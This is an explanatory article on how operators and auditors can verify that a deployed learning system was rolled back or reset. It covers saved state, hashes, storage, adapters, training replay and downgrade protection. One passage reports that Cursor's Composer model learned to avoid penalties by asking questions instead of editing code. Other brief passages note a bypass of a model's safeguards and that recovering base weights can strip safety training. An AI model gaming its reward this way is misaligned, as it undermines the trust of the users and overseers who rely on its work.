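# Verifying that a deployed learning system can be reset or rolled back

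## What a rollback has to restore

A machine-learning system is deployed once people outside the team that built it use it. Examples include a chatbot that answers a shop's customers and a feed that picks the next video. Many such systems keep changing after release, as their operators retrain them on new data, edit their instructions and let them gather notes about users. Sometimes a change makes the system worse. A rollback returns the system to a particular earlier version. The practice comes from ordinary software, where engineers keep old releases so that they can restore one when a new one fails. With a learning system, it is harder to specify what the old release consisted of, and it is hard for an outsider to check that it was actually restored.

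That check involves an operator and an auditor. The operator is the company or public body that runs the system and controls its saved versions. The auditor is an outsider, such as a regulator's inspector, who has to judge the operator's claims with limited access.

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-support assistant on a language model with 70 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Every night the retailer trains the model further on that day's conversations, and by morning it puts the new weights into service. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system trained daily by its operator on the same day's user logs, so this schedule is realistic. The retailer's assistant also has a memory store, a database of notes about individual customers. After 200 nights the retailer has produced 201 versions of the weights, counting the original, and customers have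 begun to complain that the assistant promises refunds the retailer does not give.

### Rollback, reset, shutdown and unlearning

The retailer could roll back to an earlier version of the system, such as the one from night 150. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model and returned to an earlier version. A reset would restore the original weights, empty the memory store, and keep nothing from the 200 nights of learning.

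A shutdown stops a service but does not restore an earlier state. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users because the US government had put export controls on them and the company could not check users' nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a newer safety filter than it had before. An operator's promise that it can always switch a system off therefore does not cover rolling the system back.

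Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data while keeping everything else the model has learned. The retailer might try it if a customer demanded that her conversations be taken out of the model. Rolling the weights back to the night before her first conversation would also remove their influence, but it would erase everything the model learned afterward.

### The parts that hold state

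State, in an engineer's sense, is anything the system stores that can alter its next answer. The weights are only one part of it.

| Part | In the support assistant | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's 70 billion parameters | Every night |
| Adapters | A small set of added weights for warranty questions | When the retailer retrains it |
| Prompts and settings | Standing instructions, and how long the model may reason | Whenever staff edit them |
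| Safety filters | Smaller models that block some requests and answers | After a new kind of misuse |
| Routing rules | Which model gets which question | As costs and traffic shift |
| Retrieval index | A searchable copy of manuals and refund policies | When documents change |
| User memory | Notes on each customer's orders and complaints | During conversations |
| Caches | Results of earlier computation, kept for reuse | Constantly |

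Operators already change all of these in live systems, at very different speeds. Weights change fastest in recommenders. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the live-stream advertising system of the Chinese company Kuaishou, which serves more than 400 million people a day. The training platform continuously feeds the model small batches of fresh request logs and user reactions, and periodically copies the updated weights to the machines that answer requests. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes another recommender, whose live model has typically trained on events less than an hour old. Training in systems like these has no natural stopping points, so someone has to decide what counts as a version. The sensible unit is probably each set of weights copied into service.

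Coding assistants have also started to learn from their users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its model Composer on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live sessions, converts users' responses into a reward, adjusts all the weights, runs test suites on the result and deploys it if the tests show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. It can introduce faults that are hard to notice. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Cursor found this through monitoring and changed the reward. A fault like this may build up over many versions that each passed their tests, which makes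 it hard to identify a known-good version, meaning a saved version that passed its tests and predates the fault.

An adapter is a small removable set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the base weights stay fixed. *Latent Residual Reasoning for Ranking in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes Refiner, a set of added parameters that works much like an adapter. Each day its operator freezes that day's copy of the main ranking model and trains only the additions, so they belong with that day's base. Apple's adapters were tied to their base more strictly. Apple gave app developers training files that matched one specific version of the model in its operating system, so a new base model meant retraining the adapter. In the Apple developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer asked about files for the next system and was told that Apple no longer supports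 adapters as of OS 27. A developer who kept an exact copy of an old adapter may soon have no compatible base model to use it with.

Prompts and settings need no training, which makes them easy to change and easy to leave out of a backup. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about its coding tool, in the spring of 2026, to three changes outside the model:

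- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it shipped a change to the handling of idle sessions. A bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, until a fix on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions) to make answers shorter. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company took the line out on April 20.

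For any one model, the weights were presumably identical before, during and after all three faults. Restoring last month's weights would have fixed nothing.

An old prompt can also return by accident. In July 2025, an update to code upstream of xAI's chatbot Grok reactivated deprecated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours before the bot went offline, according to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update left old instructions running in an otherwise current system, and a careless rollback could produce the same mixture.

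Fable 5's filters and routing changed together. Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, so before the relaunch Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than its predecessor did. Blocked requests go to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The underlying model had not fundamentally changed, according to Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed*. Some routers also learn. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI kept training the router that chose between GPT-5's fast and slow models, using signals that included when users switched models. Restoring a model's old weights but keeping a new router could therefore give users a different mix of models than before.

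The retrieval index is the searchable store from which a system fetches documents or products, and operators often update it on its own schedule. *Beyond Co-purchase Relation* (2026) reports that the online marketplace Allegro refreshes its index daily, retrains its model only periodically, and can change the rules about which product categories go together without retraining anything. Kuaishou re-encodes each active live advertisement every minute, and the new codes reach its index within seconds.

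The contents of a user memory store depend on the software that wrote them as well as on the user. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with notes that the model saved during a conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process added a year later and a more capable version from 2026. The 2026 version draws on many past chats and revises its entries as time passes, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore to a completed one. If the retailer restores only the weights from night 150, fifty nights of notes written by later versions stay in the database.

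Caches raise a similar problem on a shorter timescale, because results that the withdrawn version computed can keep reaching users after the rollback unless the system guards against it. *TGR* (2026), which covers a different system from TAGR, describes a store of conclusions about each user that a slow reasoning model has worked out in advance. The serving software uses a record only if it has not expired and fits the deployed model, the data format and the current vocabulary of item codes. Publishing a new model version marks incompatible records as stale, and the system gradually rebuilds them. In *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025), the operator updates only lookup tables during the day and keeps the shared layers that shape the cached values frozen.

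A saved version is a stored copy of everything needed to run the system as it was at one moment. For the retailer, that means every part in the table, all from the same night. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list tracking such versions as an unsolved problem. They point out that products like ChatGPT consist of several models and filters that change throughout their life, and that it is unclear what a registry of versions should record or how anyone would verify the entries.

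### Hashes, commitments and levels of access

A hash is a short string that a standard function computes from a file. The common function SHA-256 produces a 64-character hash, whether the file holds one sentence or 70 billion weights. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

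If the retailer publishes the hash of its night-150 files the next morning, it commits to their content without revealing it. An auditor who receives the files months later can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. An outsider could discover the content of a short file, such as a system prompt, by hashing likely wordings until one matched. The retailer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, then giving the auditor both the string and the file. An auditor checking a commitment to the weights alone would have missed all three Claude Code faults.

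How much an auditor can do with such tools depends on access. An auditor who can see only outputs sends questions as a customer would and reads the answers. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, explain that operators like this arrangement because they can keep the weights to themselves, enforce rules on use and withdraw access if harmful capabilities come to light.

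An auditor given selected files also sees some hashes, logs, test results or perhaps one saved version. The weakness is that the operator usually chooses the files.

Full access lets the auditor load any saved version and inspect the machines that serve customers. Operators resist it for commercial and security reasons, and Bluemke and colleagues add that an overseer who sees everything could misuse that access and would also need oversight. Even full access does not show how a model will behave. Reuel and colleagues note that mathematical methods for proving this quickly become too complex at the size of current models.

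### Four claims an auditor may have to accept

After a rollback, or before anyone needs one, an operator may ask an auditor to believe any of the following:

1. A saved version exists.
2. The operator can restore it within a stated time.
3. It is the version now running.
4. Nothing of the withdrawn version remains.

A hash that matches an old commitment is strong evidence that the operator kept the file, but no evidence that the file still runs. The retailer may have replaced the software that loads it, or kept the weights but lost the index that went with them. Similarly, an Apple developer can have an adapter that no current system accepts.

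Measuring the speed of recovery calls for a restoration drill, in which the operator restores a saved version while somebody times the process and tests the result. But a drill is temporary and may take place on spare machines, so it doesn't show that the deployed system has been rolled back. If the retailer restores the version from night 150 in forty minutes on Tuesday, customers may still be talking to the version from night 200 on Wednesday.

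Verifying a rollback also requires checking that the restored version is the one in service. Bluemke and colleagues call the general difficulty the edit problem, meaning that whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. The version a company tests can also differ from the one its customers use without any bad faith. When users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's internal use and tests did not at first reproduce the faults, in part because of an unrelated experiment that ran only inside the company. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public build. Evidence about the running version also goes out of date. Reuel and colleagues observe that systems may change more often than anyone audits them, and Composer can change several times in a day. Proof that the version from night 150 is answering customers this morning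 would not show how long the retailer took to restore it, or whether it could do so again.

Evidence that the night 150 version has been restored does little to show that nothing remains of the withdrawn night 200 version. The night 200 weights can sit on a backup disk while the older version serves every customer. Traces in memory are harder to find. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users on its help pages that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and that the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

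Keeping old versions also conflicts with destroying withdrawn ones. If the retailer stores all 201 versions so that it can always go back, it also stores the faulty ones, which it may want for finding out what went wrong. If an auditor asks for proof that old versions survive and withdrawn ones are gone, the operator must first state which versions should be kept and which destroyed.

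## Saving a state that can be restored

What the retailer should save each night depends on how it plans to use the copy. It needs the complete saved version from night 150 to put that night's assistant back in front of customers, and it needs more than that to resume the nightly training from that point and arrive at the same night-151 version as before.

### What training needs besides the weights

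At each training step, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how a small change to that weight would affect the model's errors. A routine called the optimizer then calculates how much to change each weight. Two common optimizers, Adam and its variant AdamW, keep two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and use both to calculate the next change.

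Two copies of a model can have identical weights and still diverge at the next training step if their optimizer values differ. Suppose that, for one weight, the running average of gradients is 0.02 in the first copy and −0.02 in the second, and that the next batch gives both copies a gradient of 0.01. The Adam optimizer normally mixes nine parts of the old average with one part of the new gradient, so the averages become 0.019 and −0.017. The first copy then lowers the weight and the second raises it. For this reason, *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) counts a rerun of training as exact only if the optimizer values match as well as the weights.

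A full training state consists of the weights, the optimizer values, the random seeds, the position in the step-size schedule, and the position in the training data. The last three take up almost no space. An operator that saved only the weights can still continue training from them, with the optimizer's running averages restarting from zero, but the resulting night-151 version will differ from the one its customers used. Serving the old version doesn't require the rest of the training state, since the optimizer plays no part in answering questions.

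### Storage for 200 nights

The retailer's 70 billion weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. During training, the software commonly keeps a second copy of the weights at 32 bits, called master weights, because many individual changes are so small that they would be lost to rounding at 16 bits. The master weights take four bytes each, and the two optimizer values take another eight. With the 16-bit copy included, the whole state takes 14 bytes per weight, or 980 GB.

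The retailer could instead freeze the original weights and train only an adapter. An adapter with 0.5% as many weights as the model would have 350 million weights and take up 0.7 GB.

| Saved each night | One night | 200 nights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 140 GB | 28 TB |
| Full training state | 980 GB | 196 TB |
| Adapter | 0.7 GB | 140 GB, plus 140 GB for the base |
| Adapter with its training state | 4.9 GB | 980 GB, plus 140 GB for the base |

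Even 196 TB fits on about ten large hard disks, not counting backups. But an operator that deployed new weights every hour instead of every day would need 24 times as much space, and would have to delete some of its old versions.

The retailer could save the 16-bit weights every night, for quick rollback, and the full training state only once a week. Twenty-nine weekly states take about 28 TB, so the weekly states and nightly weights together need 56 TB. The retailer could then serve any night's version immediately, and could restart training from a full state saved at most six nights earlier.

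An operator who thins out saved versions can later return only to those that were kept. Communications Mining, a product from the automation software company UiPath, learns to label business messages from examples that users have annotated. Users can roll back only to versions that they or the software have pinned. Rolling back also resets the annotations to those that trained the chosen version. Before rolling back, the software pins the current trained version as a backup, but any annotations captured by a version still in training are lost. UiPath advises users not to rely too much on the feature.

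### Removable adapters

The most widely used kind of adapter comes from a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If the adapter's rank is 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W.

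As long as the software keeps BA separate from W, removing the adapter restores the base model exactly, because the base never changed. For the retailer, that would reset the weights. Returning to night 150 also requires a saved copy of that night's adapter and the exact base it was trained on.

Operators often merge the adapter into the base so that the model has no extra calculations to do when it answers. However, subtracting the adapter later may not restore the original weights exactly, because of rounding. Many models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the next numbers below and above 1 are 0.9961 and 1.0078. Suppose a weight is exactly 1 and the adapter adds 0.003. The sum, 1.003, rounds to 1. When the operator later subtracts 0.003, the result is 0.997, which rounds to 0.9961 instead of returning to 1.

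Such errors are small and may not visibly change the answers, but the recovered file would no longer match the hash in an old commitment. 32-bit arithmetic makes the errors far smaller but doesn't guarantee that the base is restored exactly. The retailer can avoid the problem by keeping an untouched copy of the base and reloading it.

### Can an operator undo changes to shared weights?

Cursor retrains all of Composer's weights, so there is no adapter to remove. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, argues that nobody can reliably undo this kind of training without a snapshot of the original weights. Konduru reasons that each weight contributes to many behaviours, so training for a new behaviour also disturbs the old ones. Someone with only the changed weights would have to infer the originals, and many different starting weights could have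 led to much the same result.

To measure how far an attempted return succeeds, Konduru proposes a recoverability factor:

RF = 1 − KL(original, recovered) / KL(original, adapted).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when they are the same. Suppose a customer asks for a refund after the deadline, and the model's next word can only be "no" or "yes". The original model gives "no" a probability of 80%. After 200 nights of training this has fallen to 50%, and an attempted repair brings it back to 75%. The two divergences are then

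- KL(original, adapted) = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193
- KL(original, recovered) = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.75) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.25) ≈ 0.007

and the recoverability factor is 1 − 0.007/0.193, or about 0.96. A real measurement averages the divergences over many prompts and covers every word the model might produce.

A factor of 1 means the measured behaviour has returned completely, and 0 means the repair achieved nothing. Konduru gives the range as 0 to 1, but the formula goes negative if a repair makes the behaviour worse. The factor is also relative, so the same leftover difference gives a higher factor when the original change was larger. An auditor should ask for both divergences as well as the ratio.

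Konduru tested the idea on two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights. In one set of runs, Konduru altered the shared weights directly, at three strengths. The divergence from the original was 0.169, 6.347 and 14.747 for the smaller model, and 0.355, 8.780 and 15.581 for the larger. In the other runs, Konduru trained a removable component and then took it out, after which the divergence fell below one millionth. Konduru reports a factor of 0 for the altered weights and 1 for the removable component.

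The zero recoverability for the altered weights follows from an assumption. Konduru reasons that nothing can be restored without a snapshot, and so sets the divergence after the reset equal to the divergence before it. For the smaller model at the middle strength, this gives 1 − 6.347/6.347 = 0, and it would give 0 for any model. The results are also inconsistent. A separate table gives the altered weights 30% recoverability at 1.5 billion weights, 40% at 3 billion and 10% at 7 billion, although the description of the experiment lists no 7-billion model.

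More seriously, the comparison is really between keeping the original weights and discarding them. In the runs with a removable component, the original weights stayed frozen in the model throughout, so Konduru in effect had a snapshot of them. The runs with altered weights had no snapshot. If the retailer has a good copy of the night-150 weights, it can restore them exactly, however it trained the model on later nights.

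### Recovering weights that nobody saved

A model's original weights can sometimes be recovered without a snapshot. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) reconstructed a base model's weights from several fine-tuned versions, each made by merging a different LoRA adapter into that base. They did not have the base or the separate adapters.

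The method relies on the fact that every version equals the same unknown matrix W plus a different low-rank change. For each matrix in the model, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Average the versions to get a first estimate of W.
2. Subtract the estimate from each version, and keep only the strongest components of the difference, up to the rank of the adapter. This is an estimate of that version's change.
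3. Subtract each estimated change from its version, and average the results to get a better estimate of W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops improving.

The procedure needs no training data and never runs the model. Horwitz and colleagues recovered the original weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion from five fine-tuned versions, using adapters that users had published online. For the language model Mistral-7B, they used twelve versions from one kind of fine-tuning and eight from another. With the twelve versions, the typical squared error per weight fell from about 10⁻⁹ in a fine-tuned model to about 10⁻¹⁷ in the recovered one. With the eight, it fell from about 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻²². The recovered models produced outputs very similar to those of the originals. Horwitz and colleagues estimate that a cluster of desktop graphics cards can recover Mistral-7B in under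 five minutes.

The retailer could not count on this procedure as a backup. It works when several independent adapters start from the same base. If the retailer instead merged each night's adapter into the previous night's model, every later version would contain the first night's change. The procedure could not separate that change from the base, so it might return the night-1 weights as the original. Horwitz and colleagues did not try it on models whose weights had all been retrained, which they consider probably the hardest case.

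Horwitz and colleagues present their result as a security weakness because someone could use it to remove safety training that a developer had added through LoRA. It also means that someone may still be able to recover a base model that an operator has deleted, if enough merged versions survive.

### Replaying training from a log

An operator can store one full training state and a record of each later step, then repeat those steps to rebuild a later version, instead of storing every version. Abdullah X built such a system mainly to repeat training without some of the data, but also tested it with all the data.

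For each small batch, the software writes a 32-byte record containing the random seed, the learning rate (which sets the size of the step), the step number, a short tag for the examples and their order, and fields for checking and grouping. A separate file lists the examples by identifier. In a run on Pythia 2.8B, an open model with about 2.8 billion weights, the log and the list together took 4.1 MB, compared with 11.1 GB for the starting state. At four bytes per weight, the weights alone account for the size of the starting state, so it doesn't include AdamW's two values, presumably because training had not begun. A state saved partway through training would be larger.

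The replay exactly reproduced all 2,775,208,960 weights and the optimizer values. It took 3,192 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. Replays of a smaller Pythia model and of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B were also exact.

The log for Pythia 2.8B comes to about 200 bytes per training example. If the retailer trained on 100,000 conversations a night, its log would grow by 20 MB a night, reaching 4 GB after 200 nights. The retailer would also have to keep the conversations themselves, because the log contains only their identifiers. Keeping them could conflict with customers' deletion requests.

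Replay is also slow. If each night's training takes four hours, rebuilding night 150 takes 25 days from the original model, or 12 hours from a full training state saved on night 147. In an emergency, the retailer would rather have the weights ready to load. The log is more useful to an auditor who wants to check that a saved version came from the training the operator describes, which is the purpose of sealed training records.

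### Why identical reruns give different weights

Replay works only if repeating a step gives exactly the same result, and by default it often doesn't. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Computers also round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the next larger number the format can represent is 100,000,008. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

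A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, which may finish in a different order each time, and the order affects how the total is rounded. The differences are usually tiny, but they can grow over a long training run because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

Abdullah X used the following settings to remove these differences:

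| Source of variation | Setting that controls it |
|---|---|
| Random choices | Fix the seeds of Python, NumPy, PyTorch and CUDA, and set them again for every small batch |
| Software that times several routines and picks the fastest | Turn off cuDNN benchmarking |
| Parallel sums in varying order | Require deterministic routines in PyTorch and cuDNN, and give the cuBLAS library a fixed working memory (CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8) |
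| GPUs that shorten 32-bit numbers to multiply them faster | Turn off the TF32 format |
| Different chips or software releases | Use the same GPU type, software versions and number format |

The last row is the hardest to maintain for long. As Abdullah X notes, PyTorch's developers do not guarantee identical results across releases, platforms or devices. A retailer that replaces its GPUs after 100 nights may no longer be able to replay the earlier part of its log exactly. It should therefore save a complete copy of the software with the log, and may have to keep some of the old machines.

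Abdullah X ran every experiment on a single GPU and leaves open whether the method stays exact across several, but the retailer's 980 GB training state would need at least thirteen GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Those GPUs would have to combine their gradients, which adds more sums whose order can vary. The operator also has to keep the log during training, because it probably cannot reconstruct the seeds and the order of the examples afterward.

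### How long operators promise to keep old models

All three designs fail if the operator, or the company that supplies its base model, discards a file needed to restore the earlier state. Developers of large models have made some public promises about old versions, but most of these promises concern access rather than storage.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to doing the same from then on for models in significant internal use. Its stated aim was to be able to make past models available again. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

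The promise does not cover continued access. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and once a model is retired, requests to it fail. Anthropic announced on June 5, 2026, that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1, and did so on August 5. Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of the company's chat site can still use the model, and developers can apply for access. Anthropic has not committed to doing this for every model, because the cost of serving old models grows roughly in proportion to their number.

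The promise also doesn't mention system prompts, filters or optimizer values. Wording like Anthropic's is unclear when applied to a system that changes every night, since the retailer might count its 201 versions as one released model and keep only the latest. Outsiders also can't directly check that the files still exist.

Other companies' notice periods are longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after launch for generally available models on its Azure cloud service, and closes them to new customers after 12 months. Both companies reserve the right to retire models sooner, OpenAI for safety or compliance reasons and Microsoft for compliance or security reasons. A dangerous fault in a base model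 could therefore shorten the period in which customers can return to versions built on it.

These schedules matter to any operator that rents its base model. OpenAI will stop running customers' fine-tuned models when it deprecates the base models underneath them. If the retailer had built its assistant on a fine-tuned OpenAI model and OpenAI retired the base on night 180, the retailer could no longer use the night-150 version, even with a complete record of its own prompts, documents and training data. An operator that needs to restore versions for longer than its supplier's schedule allows has to hold the base weights itself or have a contract that requires the supplier to keep them and run them on request.

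## Choosing which version to return to, or rebuilding one

With 201 saved versions in storage, the retailer still has to decide which one to restore. Suppose that on night 140 it trained the assistant on 500 conversations that a contractor had graded, and that the contractor had marked invented refunds as excellent answers. Staff notice the refund promises on night 200. The retailer then has to do four things:

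1. Date the fault, which means finding out when its cause entered the system.
2. Find the last saved version from before that date.
3. Check that this version is still acceptable to run.
4. Weigh the harm of the fault against what the return would discard.

The last version without the contractor's conversations is from night 139. Returning to it also discards sixty later nights of updates, nearly all of them good. A retailer that went back fifty nights, to night 150, would lose most of those updates and still have the fault.

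### Dating the fault

The retailer can start from the assistant's behaviour by writing a few hundred questions about refunds and giving them to the version from night 100. If that version passes, the retailer tests the one from night 150 next, and if it fails, the one from night 50. Halving the range each time finds the first failing version among 200 in at most eight tests. Each test should load the complete saved version, with its own prompts and filters.

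Suppose the search ends at night 158. The retailer can then rerun that version several times, each time replacing a different part with its night-157 copy. If restoring the older prompt fixes the fault, as it would have fixed one of the three Claude Code faults, the weights can stay as they are.

The halving method assumes that every version after the first bad one is also bad. It can mislead when a fault comes and goes, or when it grows so slowly that neighbouring versions score almost the same.

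Even if night 158 is correctly identified as the first version to fail the test, it would be the wrong date for choosing a version to restore. Perhaps the contractor's batch made refund promises only slightly more likely at first, and nightly training on customers' favorable reactions strengthened the habit until a version failed. The versions from nights 140 to 157 pass the test, but they contain the cause. As Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), each training update builds on all the earlier ones, so everything that follows a training example depends on it in some way. If the retailer resumed training from night 157, the fault would probably return.

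The retailer therefore has to trace the fault to particular training examples. It can then choose a starting point using the rule in Abdullah X's replay software, which selects the latest training state saved before the earliest optimizer step that used any of those examples.

Off-by-one errors are easy to make here because numbering conventions differ. Abdullah X numbers each saved state by the step about to run, whereas the retailer names each version after the night that produced it, so its night-140 version already contains the bad batch. If the retailer saves a full training state after nights 7, 14, 21 and so on, the state from night 140 also contains the bad batch, and the latest clean one is from night 133.

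Sometimes the records only narrow the cause down to a range, such as nights 130 to 140. It is then usually better to go back to night 129, even if that means losing up to ten nights of good updates, because a version from even one night too late would still contain the fault.

### Why an old version may be forbidden

Old versions can have known security holes. The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates securely, describes a rollback attack, also commonly called a downgrade attack, in which an attacker offers a device files older than those it has already received. The device cannot detect that the files are obsolete and installs them, and the attacker later exploits their holes.

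Rolling back a learned system could also restore its old weaknesses. Restoring Claude Fable 5 exactly as it was before June 12 would bring back a filter that Amazon researchers had found a way around. Similarly, if the retailer returned to an earlier version of its assistant, anyone who had kept prompts that defeated that version could use them again.

Work on The Update Framework began in 2009 and drew on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. The framework protects devices with four kinds of signed file:

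- The targets file lists the hash and size of every approved software file.
- The snapshot file lists the current version number of every targets file.
- The timestamp file contains the version number of the current snapshot, and an automated process signs a new one at regular intervals.
- The root file lists the keys that may sign the others.

A device stores the version numbers it has accepted and rejects any file with a lower one. It also rejects expired files, so an attacker can't keep it on an old version indefinitely by resending the same files. The snapshot prevents a mix-and-match attack, in which a device accepts a combination of files that were never current together. The retailer could use a similar signed list to stop anyone from restoring the night-139 weights with the night-60 filters.

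This still allows a legitimate rollback, because the version number belongs to the signed list, not the software. To return to night 139, the retailer would create and sign list number 201, containing the hashes of the night-139 files. Devices would accept it because 201 is higher than 200. An attacker who replayed the original list number 139 would fail, even though its signature is genuine. The protection depends on who can sign a new list, which is why The Update Framework advises keeping the important keys offline and allows an operator to require several signatures.

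Uptane, a related framework for the small computers in cars, adds a separate check on the software itself. An online server called the Director chooses what each car should install, while a separate repository lists all approved software under keys that stay offline. A car rejects any software with a lower release counter than the version it would replace, so an attacker who takes over the Director can't make cars install an obsolete version.

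Uptane describes two ways for a manufacturer to keep rollback possible. The manufacturer can give every version the same counter, which is simple but lets an attacker who controls the Director install any of them, so Uptane advises against it. The preferred way is to raise the counter whenever older versions have become dangerous. To return to one of them later, the manufacturer uses the offline keys to give that version a higher counter, which is more cumbersome.

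Nordic Semiconductor's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, which covers the startup software of small devices, recommends keeping such a counter separate from the ordinary version number. Developers raise the counter only when a release fixes a security flaw, so a device can still return to an earlier version with the same counter value, but not to one with a lower value.

Suppose the retailer discovers that customers can trick the assistant into revealing other people's addresses. If it fixed this on night 120 and raised the counter from 1 to 2, it can still return to the night-139 version. If the fix came on night 170, the night-139 version is below the minimum. The retailer would have to add the fix to that version, test the combination and sign it with a counter of 2. This is quick if the fix was a new filter, but slower if it was extra training. People with access to the offline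 keys could also raise the counter of the unrepaired version, so the rule depends on them not doing that.

A minimum version can also prevent recovery. Microsoft's *Seamless crisis prevention and recovery* requires a device to return to its last known good firmware if an update fails its integrity checks. A device that had already raised its minimum to the new version could not return to the earlier one, so an operator should raise the minimum only after confirming that the new version works.

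Attackers can also exploit the rule by raising the version numbers so high that every genuine update looks like a rollback, which The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack. The operator can recover by replacing the timestamp or snapshot keys, which makes devices discard the inflated numbers. Developers can also implement the checks incorrectly. According to *CVE-2022-29173* (2022), a public vulnerability record, such an error in a version of The Update Framework written in the programming language Go meant that attackers could make devices install older software.

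### What the retailer would lose

If the night-139 version is permitted, the retailer has to decide whether returning to it is worthwhile. At 100,000 conversations a night, going back would discard the effects of 6.1 million conversations to remove the effects of 500. To estimate what would be lost, the retailer can give the versions from nights 139 and 200 the same questions from the past week and compare their answers. If training since night 139 mainly taught the assistant about new products, a current retrieval index may make up for much of the loss, although the retailer would have to test the old weights with the new index.

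| Option | Is the cause still in the weights? | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Keep night 200 and filter out refund promises | Yes | Little, if the filter works |
| Restore night 139 | No | Sixty nights of updates |
| Restore night 139, then retrain without the bad examples | No | The same updates, until retraining finishes |

For a serious fault, the last option is probably the best. Retraining would start from the full training state of night 133 and repeat 67 nights. At four hours each, that would take 268 hours, or about 11 days. New conversations would keep arriving, so the retailer would need a little over 13 days to catch up.

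The retailer would also have to review the later conversations. From night 140 on, some contain refund promises by the faulty assistant, along with thanks from pleased customers. Training on these could teach the assistant the same habit again. The retailer can leave them out, but it can't recover the conversations customers would have had with a sound assistant.

### When every trained version is affected

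The contractor's batch arrived late and all at once, but the retailer would be worse off if a faulty feedback button had recorded some complaints as praise since launch. Every version from night 1 onward would have been trained on bad examples, and only the original model would be clean. Resetting to the original would remove the effects of those examples along with everything else the assistant had learned, so the retailer would want to rebuild the model from its good data. If the original model were also affected, only its supplier could rebuild it.

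Rebuilding is cheaper if the operator has prepared for it. Bourtoule and colleagues designed a training method called SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each example in exactly one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and share nothing between the models.
3. Divide each shard into slices. Train on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving the model before adding each new slice.
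4. To answer a question, ask all the models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.

To remove an example, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the copy saved before that model trained on the slice with the example. The retailer's nightly versions resemble a single shard with one slice per night.

Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each. Training a shard's model on one slice, then two, and so on up to 50 takes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 units of work. If the unwanted example is in the last slice, the operator repeats only the final 50 units, which is 25.5 times less work. Only one of the 20 models needs retraining, so removing a single example could at best be 510 times faster than retraining all of them from the start.

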